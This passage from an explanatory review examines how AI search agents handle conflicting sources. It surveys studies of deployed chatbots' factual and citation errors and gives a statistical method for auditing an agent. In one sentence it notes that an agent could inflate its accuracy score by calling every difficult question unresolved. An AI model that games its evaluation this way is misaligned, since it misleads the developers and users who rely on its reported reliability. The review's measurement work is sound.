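The scores are more clearly useful as a warning to the agent. In another experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions using ten search results, then answered again after seeing which of the results' claims conflicted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to consider the evidence carefully. Among questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

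One model, asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then changed its answer because several misleading pages contradicted it. The method gives every document equal weight, so an agent still has to judge the sources before acting on the warning.

### How much disagreement to report

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring both the share of conflicts between sources that a report discloses and the average time an expert needs to verify a claim. Improving one can worsen the other. If an agent found 30 blogs with the wrong start date for Aldermere's fee, a report that discussed all of them would do well on disclosure but take far longer to check.

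Letting agents settle every conflict silently is risky. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that a named news site had given a different answer from theirs. The models were barely more willing to change their answers for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and a site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability. The models are now fairly old, but the newer and larger ones were no better. AI answers may also sound too certain by default. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that adding search reduced cautious wording by up to 60%, while confident wording remained.

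Users want an agent to do more than list everything it found. In a survey of 299 Americans by Ashkinaze and colleagues, most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and said they would trust it less if it didn't. In *First Impressions* (2026), the share of participants who felt they had enough information fell from 89.3% to 80.6% when an AI summary conflicted with user reviews. That drop may be reasonable, since people should want more information when sources conflict. User satisfaction is a poor guide here, because *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people's trust in an answer doesn't always match its quality.

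An agent should report a conflict if it could change what the reader does or if the reader is likely to come across the other answer. If the primary document settles the question, the agent should give that answer first and mention a common wrong date in one sentence. If the conflict remains open, the agent should give each date with its source and explain what would settle the question.

An agent can still give useful advice when it can't resolve conflicting dates. If it doesn't know whether the $3 fee starts on June 1 or July 1, it can say so and suggest that the driver avoid a fine by paying $3 from June 1 or checking the price on the machine.

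Developers should track both how often the agent commits to an answer and how often it is right, as *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) did for nine search and AI systems. Otherwise, an agent could improve its accuracy by calling every difficult question unresolved. The agent can log the conflicts it leaves out of the answer, along with their sources, so that anyone who doubts the answer can check them.

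## How often deployed assistants get facts wrong

Most of the error rates so far come from agents that researchers ran in their own test setups. Other studies have tested the assistants that companies offer the public, which use each company's own search. The error rates in these studies range from about 4% to more than 70%, mainly because the studies use different kinds of questions and define errors differently.

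### Same-day news in six languages

The largest of these tests used news that was only hours old. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected articles from six BBC services for 14 days in February 2026 and had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search on. The wrong options included near misses, such as a figure close to the right one.

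| Model | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Search did much of the work. On the English questions, switching it off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

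The list of options also helped. The researchers asked the questions from one later day, April 6, with and without options. Without the options, the average score fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three AI judges graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o mini about 22, though Gemini's results for that day did not include Hindi or French. People rarely give a chatbot five possible answers, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to everyday use, even though they come from a single day.

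### Finding the wrong page

Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. It had misread the right page in only 3.3%. The judges agreed unanimously on 54.5% of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failures to find the right page far outnumbered misreadings.

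Some of the remaining errors would hardly have misled anyone. When asked which department India's foreign intelligence service is part of, GPT-5 chose the option for the Ministry of External Affairs, but then correctly explained that the service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat.

All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English pages often gave different figures. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, citing another site. The test itself may have widened the gap, because the researchers sent all their queries from US servers, which may have favored English results, and because BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which the models found harder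 in every language.

The chatbots often couldn't or didn't use the article behind the question. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, and three of the six models cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of their answers. They still got 69% to 90% of the questions right by relying on other outlets.

The test is also limited because it counted an answer as correct if it matched the BBC article, whether or not the article had the best figure. The BBC said that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from each season's figures, answered five million, and lost the point. An agent that checked primary documents could lose points in the same way whenever a news report had rounded a number or got it wrong.

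In another case, both Claude's answer and the official answer were faulty. The BBC gave the budget of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* as "less than C$5m ($3.6m; £2.6m) per episode". Claude found a page that gave $3.6 million without naming the currency, and answered C$3.6 million. The official answer was C$5 million, which leaves out "less than".

### Errors about dates

The judges put only 27 of the 1,497 errors (1.8%) in the category for confused or outdated times. Suzgun and colleagues think this is an undercount, because many mistakes about dates ended up in the category for pages with different details. They describe models confusing the date of an event with the date of publication, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. Giving March 9 or March 3 as the day Aldermere's drivers began to pay more would be the same kind of mistake.

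The study doesn't report accuracy on date questions separately, but it describes one failure. A Turkish question asked which ceremony had led to criminal complaints against a former governor, Mustafa Çiftçi. The right date was February 4, 2021. GPT-5 wrote that a newspaper clearly gave February 4, 2023, which has the right day and month but the wrong year. That date wasn't one of the options, and GPT-5 selected February 6, 2023 instead.

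Gemini 3 Pro made a different kind of mistake when asked when a town councillor learned that his wife had survived a school shooting. The BBC's answer was after 5 p.m. Gemini had found that the lockdown began at 1:20 p.m. and lasted "more than two hours", so it answered 3:30 p.m. That was an estimate of when the evacuation took place, but the councillor could have heard from his wife at any time afterwards.

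Assistants can also give a figure for the wrong period. The BBC reported that US tariff revenue reached $240 billion in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion, which one of its sources had given as an annualized rate (the current pace projected over a full year).

### Questions with a false premise

Users often misremember details, so the researchers also introduced a factual mistake into each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". The four models in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days.

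| Model | Right answer despite the false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing would have scored about 17%. One question, which asked for Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name, was based on the false premise that he had died at 84. His father, the civil rights leader, was the one who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and didn't mention that he was alive.

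The first column probably understates how well the models would do in conversation. In one question, the researchers credited a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, although it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot writing freely could give the figure and correct the source, but in this test choosing 53% counted as an error. The second column is more useful for judging whether an assistant will correct a user. In that column, GPT-5 missed nearly two thirds of the mistakes.

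Assistants seem to do better with well-known falsehoods. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Assistants probably handle well-known falsehoods better because journalists write articles refuting propaganda, whereas nobody publishes a page to correct one user's slip.

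An agent can avoid repeating a user's mistake by checking the premise before answering the question. If a user asks why Aldermere raised its parking fee in June, the agent should first search for when the fee rose, leaving "June" out of the query. It can then start its answer with the correct date, July 1.

### Faulty sources and outdated facts

An assistant can give a true fact with a useless link, or cite a real page for a fact that is out of date. Tests that combine these faults in one score make it hard to tell which fault to fix.

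In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. The scoring covered only the article, publisher and address, so the result doesn't show how often the dates were right. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the companies have replaced the models.

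A larger study later that year, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), scored facts and sources separately. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The 271 journalists who judged 2,709 of the answers found that 45% had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially affect the reader's understanding or ability to check the answer. They found sourcing problems in 31% of answers and inaccurate facts or quotations in 20%.

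The counts in the report's appendix allow a sharper comparison. This table leaves out quotations, which the journalists rated separately:

| Assistant | Significant factual errors | Significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 135 of 678 (20%) | 160 (24%) |
| Copilot | 124 of 675 (18%) | 104 (15%) |
| Perplexity | 111 of 681 (16%) | 101 (15%) |
| Gemini | 94 of 675 (14%) | 483 (72%) |

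Gemini made the fewest factual errors but had by far the most sourcing problems. Counting problems of any kind, 76% of its answers had significant ones, which most people would take to mean that it got far more facts wrong than the others.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It often credited a broadcaster by name but linked to a different source or gave no link. The test may have encouraged this, because every prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed the instruction by mentioning the broadcaster without using its pages.

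The report describes outdated information as one of the most common kinds of factual error but gives no separate figure for it. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again a month before the question was asked. It also told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

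These errors had different causes. The vaccine article was old, so checking its date would have been enough to catch the error. In another case, Gemini described Donald Trump's return to office as only a possibility, even though the White House page it cited was up to date. It needed to read that page more carefully.

The question about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake was among the hardest, and 47% of the answers had significant problems other than sourcing. Death tolls rise for weeks after a disaster, and assistants often combined reports from different days. Giving the date of each toll would avoid most of this confusion.

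The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But they hid the assistants' names from the journalists, and each broadcaster reviewed the evidence for every significant problem. They also lifted their blocks on AI crawlers during the test, so poor access to their sites explains less of the result than it might have.

In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. There seems to have been no full follow-up in 2026. In July of that year, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event, still quoted the 2025 figures. The test is hard to repeat regularly because it relies on so many journalists, according to the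 study's report.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a smaller test that treats timeliness as a separate criterion. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which reveals inconsistency that a single-day test would miss. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy.

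### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, so many people read AI answers without opening a chatbot. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test these summaries. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times's 2026 article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind the summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers.

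Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi reports that only 39% of the summaries with Gemini 3 were both correct and fully supported.

When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google wrongly answered 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day. Google linked to three pages: a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The contradiction on Wikipedia was a good reason to look for the newspaper report, which was the best evidence.

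Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". It prefers SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set that its own staff checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two sets, which suggests that mistakes in the answer key had little effect. But this doesn't address Google's second objection, because the error rate could be higher or lower on everyday questions unlike those in SimpleQA, such as a shop's opening hours.

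The second objection also weakens the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary and that people's searches are as hard as the test questions. Many searches produce no summary, and Oumi had to repeat some of its own searches to get one.

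The support figures have another weakness. Oumi compared each summary only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and left out summaries whose passages it couldn't find. A claim that appeared elsewhere on the same page could therefore count as unsupported. Google may also have given the model text that it didn't link to. A summary failed if it contained a single unsupported extra detail, even if its answer to the question was well supported. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

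Oumi used GPT-5 to judge accuracy and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether claims were supported. A person checked only small samples of the models' decisions, including a sample of 25 correct summaries. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi++, so it benefits from attention to unsupported claims.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The four main tests differ in almost every part of their design:

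| Test | When | Questions | What counts as an error | Who judged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Published March 2025 | Identify the article an excerpt comes from | Wrong article, publisher or address | Researchers | Over 60% |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 30 news questions, based on real searches | Any significant problem with facts, sources, opinion or context | Journalists | 45% |
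| Oumi | February 2026 | 4,326 short factual questions | An answer that doesn't match the key | GPT-5 | 9% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,100 questions on same-day BBC news | The wrong option out of five | A program | 12% |

The average of these rates, about 32%, doesn't describe any particular assistant or kind of question. Results vary widely even among Google's products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers in the EBU study, AI Overviews were wrong 9% of the time in Oumi's test, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the wrong option 6% of the time on BBC news. These studies tested different products and also defined errors differently. Oumi's February results alone give an error rate of 9% if only wrong answers count, and 61% if answers that lack full support count too.

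None of these tests measures how often an assistant confuses one kind of date with another or shows whether an error came from relying on a snippet. The EBU's journalists saw the answers and links but not the steps behind them. Suzgun and colleagues recorded which pages the chatbots cited, not which ones they opened. The open rates and citation scores for research agents come from different questions and systems, so combining them with these results wouldn't supply the missing information.

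### How to audit an agent

Anyone who relies on an agent can measure these things on their own questions with saved answers, a spreadsheet and, ideally, the agent's log of searches and opened pages.

1. Choose 100 answers at random from the agent's normal work, and pick one factual claim at random from each. For an audit of dates, pick only claims that contain one.
2. Open the page cited for the claim and save a copy. Do this soon after the agent answers, because the page may change.
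3. Record whether the page supports the whole claim, including the date. If there is no citation, count the claim as unsupported.
4. Record which kind of date the agent gave and which kind the user needed.
5. Check the log to see whether the agent opened the page. If the product doesn't show this, write "unknown".
6. Check the claim against the primary document where there is one, and record separately whether it was true on the day of the answer.

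Here are four claims from an imaginary audit of answers about Aldermere:

| Claim and cited page | Supported? | True? | Kind of date | Opened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers have paid $3 since July 1 (council's page) | Yes | Yes | Effective date | Yes |
| The fee rose on June 1 (motoring blog) | Yes | No | Effective date | Yes |
| The council voted on March 3 (parking company's home page) | No | Yes | Event date | No |
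| The council voted on March 9 (Courier) | No | No | Revision date, given as an event date | No |

The second claim needs better sources, the third needs a better citation, and for the fourth, the assistant needs to open the page. A single error rate would not show these differences.

Picking one claim per answer matters because mistakes within an answer are often related. An agent that misreads one page may get five claims wrong at once, so 100 claims from ten answers would give much less information than 100 claims from 100 answers. Picking one claim also saves work, since journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a full answer could take several hours. However, a claim in a short answer is more likely to be picked than one in a long report, so an auditor who cares about long reports should sample those separately.

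Suppose 12 of the 100 claims turn out to be unsupported. The agent's true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 12%, because another 100 claims would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for percentages, gives a plausible range. Here *p* is the share of unsupported claims, *n* is the number checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

```
         p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
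range =  ------------------------------------------
                        1 + z²/n

p = 0.12, n = 100:   0.134 ± 0.064,  or about 7% to 20%
```

If an auditor repeated the process many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The ranges account for chance in which claims are sampled but not for the checker's mistakes, so a second person should judge some of the claims without seeing the first person's decisions.

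A range of 7% to 20% is enough to show that the agent needs checking, but it is too wide to detect a small improvement. If an update reduced the number of unsupported claims from 12 to 8, the new range would be about 4% to 15%, and the change could easily be luck. Checking 400 claims and finding 48 unsupported would narrow the range to about 9% to 16%.

Estimates for smaller groups within the sample are even less certain. If 30 of the 100 claims contained dates and 6 of those were unsupported, the rate for dates would be 20%, with a range of about 10% to 37%.

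Small samples also make it hard to compare claims from pages the agent opened with claims from pages it knew only from snippets. Suppose 2 of 40 claims from opened pages were unsupported (5%), compared with 10 of 60 claims from snippets (17%). The uncertainty ranges overlap, at about 1% to 17% and 9% to 28%, so the auditor should check more claims before drawing a conclusion. Even then, only a test with fetching switched on and off could show that opening the pages caused the difference.
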